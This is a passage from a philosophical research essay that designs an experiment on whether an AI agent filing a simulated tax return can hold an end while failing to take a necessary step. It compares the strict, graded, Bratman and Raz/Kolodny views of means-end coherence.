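A better experiment would measure the end, the belief and the choice in the same run. Suppose an agent has twenty steps to submit a tax return on a simulated website. After twelve steps, it learns that the return needs a form stored somewhere in a set of folders. Searching them takes seven dull steps and submitting takes one, so it has to start now. An inbox also contains easier tasks it could do instead.

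Before its next action, the agent fills in a short log with one entry for each of the four conditions: what it is trying to get done, what that requires, the latest step at which it can start, and what it will do next. It could also estimate how likely it is to finish if it doesn't start the search now. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so a single number may be a good guide to what the agent believes.

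Writing the log might prompt the agent to search. To measure this, researchers could leave the log out of some runs, and in others ask for it after the agent has chosen but before it sees the result. They should also copy the run at several points in the agent's reasoning and make each copy choose there. When Okcu and colleagues did this, the model had typically settled on its move about halfway through. When its reasoning stated a decision, its preference had nearly always settled before that statement, typically about 500 tokens earlier. A written plan may therefore report a choice the agent has already made.

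In the next stage, which would be impossible with Mara, researchers could copy a run whenever the agent's log meets the first three conditions but the agent neither plans nor starts the search. They would give each copy some extra time. In one copy, they would put the form on the screen. They would send a message correctly identifying the missed step in the second, and one wrongly identifying some other step as necessary in the third. In the fourth, they would make the folders unavailable but have the tax office offer a replacement form. For comparison, they would do the same with runs in which the agent had openly given up on filing. These comparison runs would show how often an agent takes up an end again just because it has become easy.

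| View | Do any runs meet all four conditions? | What do copies of the apparently incoherent runs do? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict view | No. The agent has dropped the end or doesn't believe it must act now. | They return to filing about as rarely as agents that have openly given up. |
| Graded view | Some may. | They usually return when given the form or a true correction, and they resist the false one. |
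| Interpretationism | Some may, if "it intends to file" predicts the copies better than a rival such as "it intends to file unless that takes seven steps". | They do what the best attribution predicts. |
| Bratman's planning view | Some may, if the agent really plans. | They return to filing and keep to the rest of the plan. |
| Raz's and Kolodny's views | Some may. | They can do the same as on the graded view. |

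If the copies returned to filing much more often than the agents that had given up, the strict view would be hard to defend. Its defenders could still say that the end disappeared for one step and came back in most of the copies, but they would need evidence for this besides the missed step. If the copies hardly ever returned, the strict explanation would be right about those runs, and on the graded view too, the agents would no longer have had the end.

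Raz and Kolodny could accept any of these results and still deny that an incoherent agent is at fault. If every agent began the search immediately, that result would fit the graded view as well as the strict one, since an agent that can lapse might not do so on this task.
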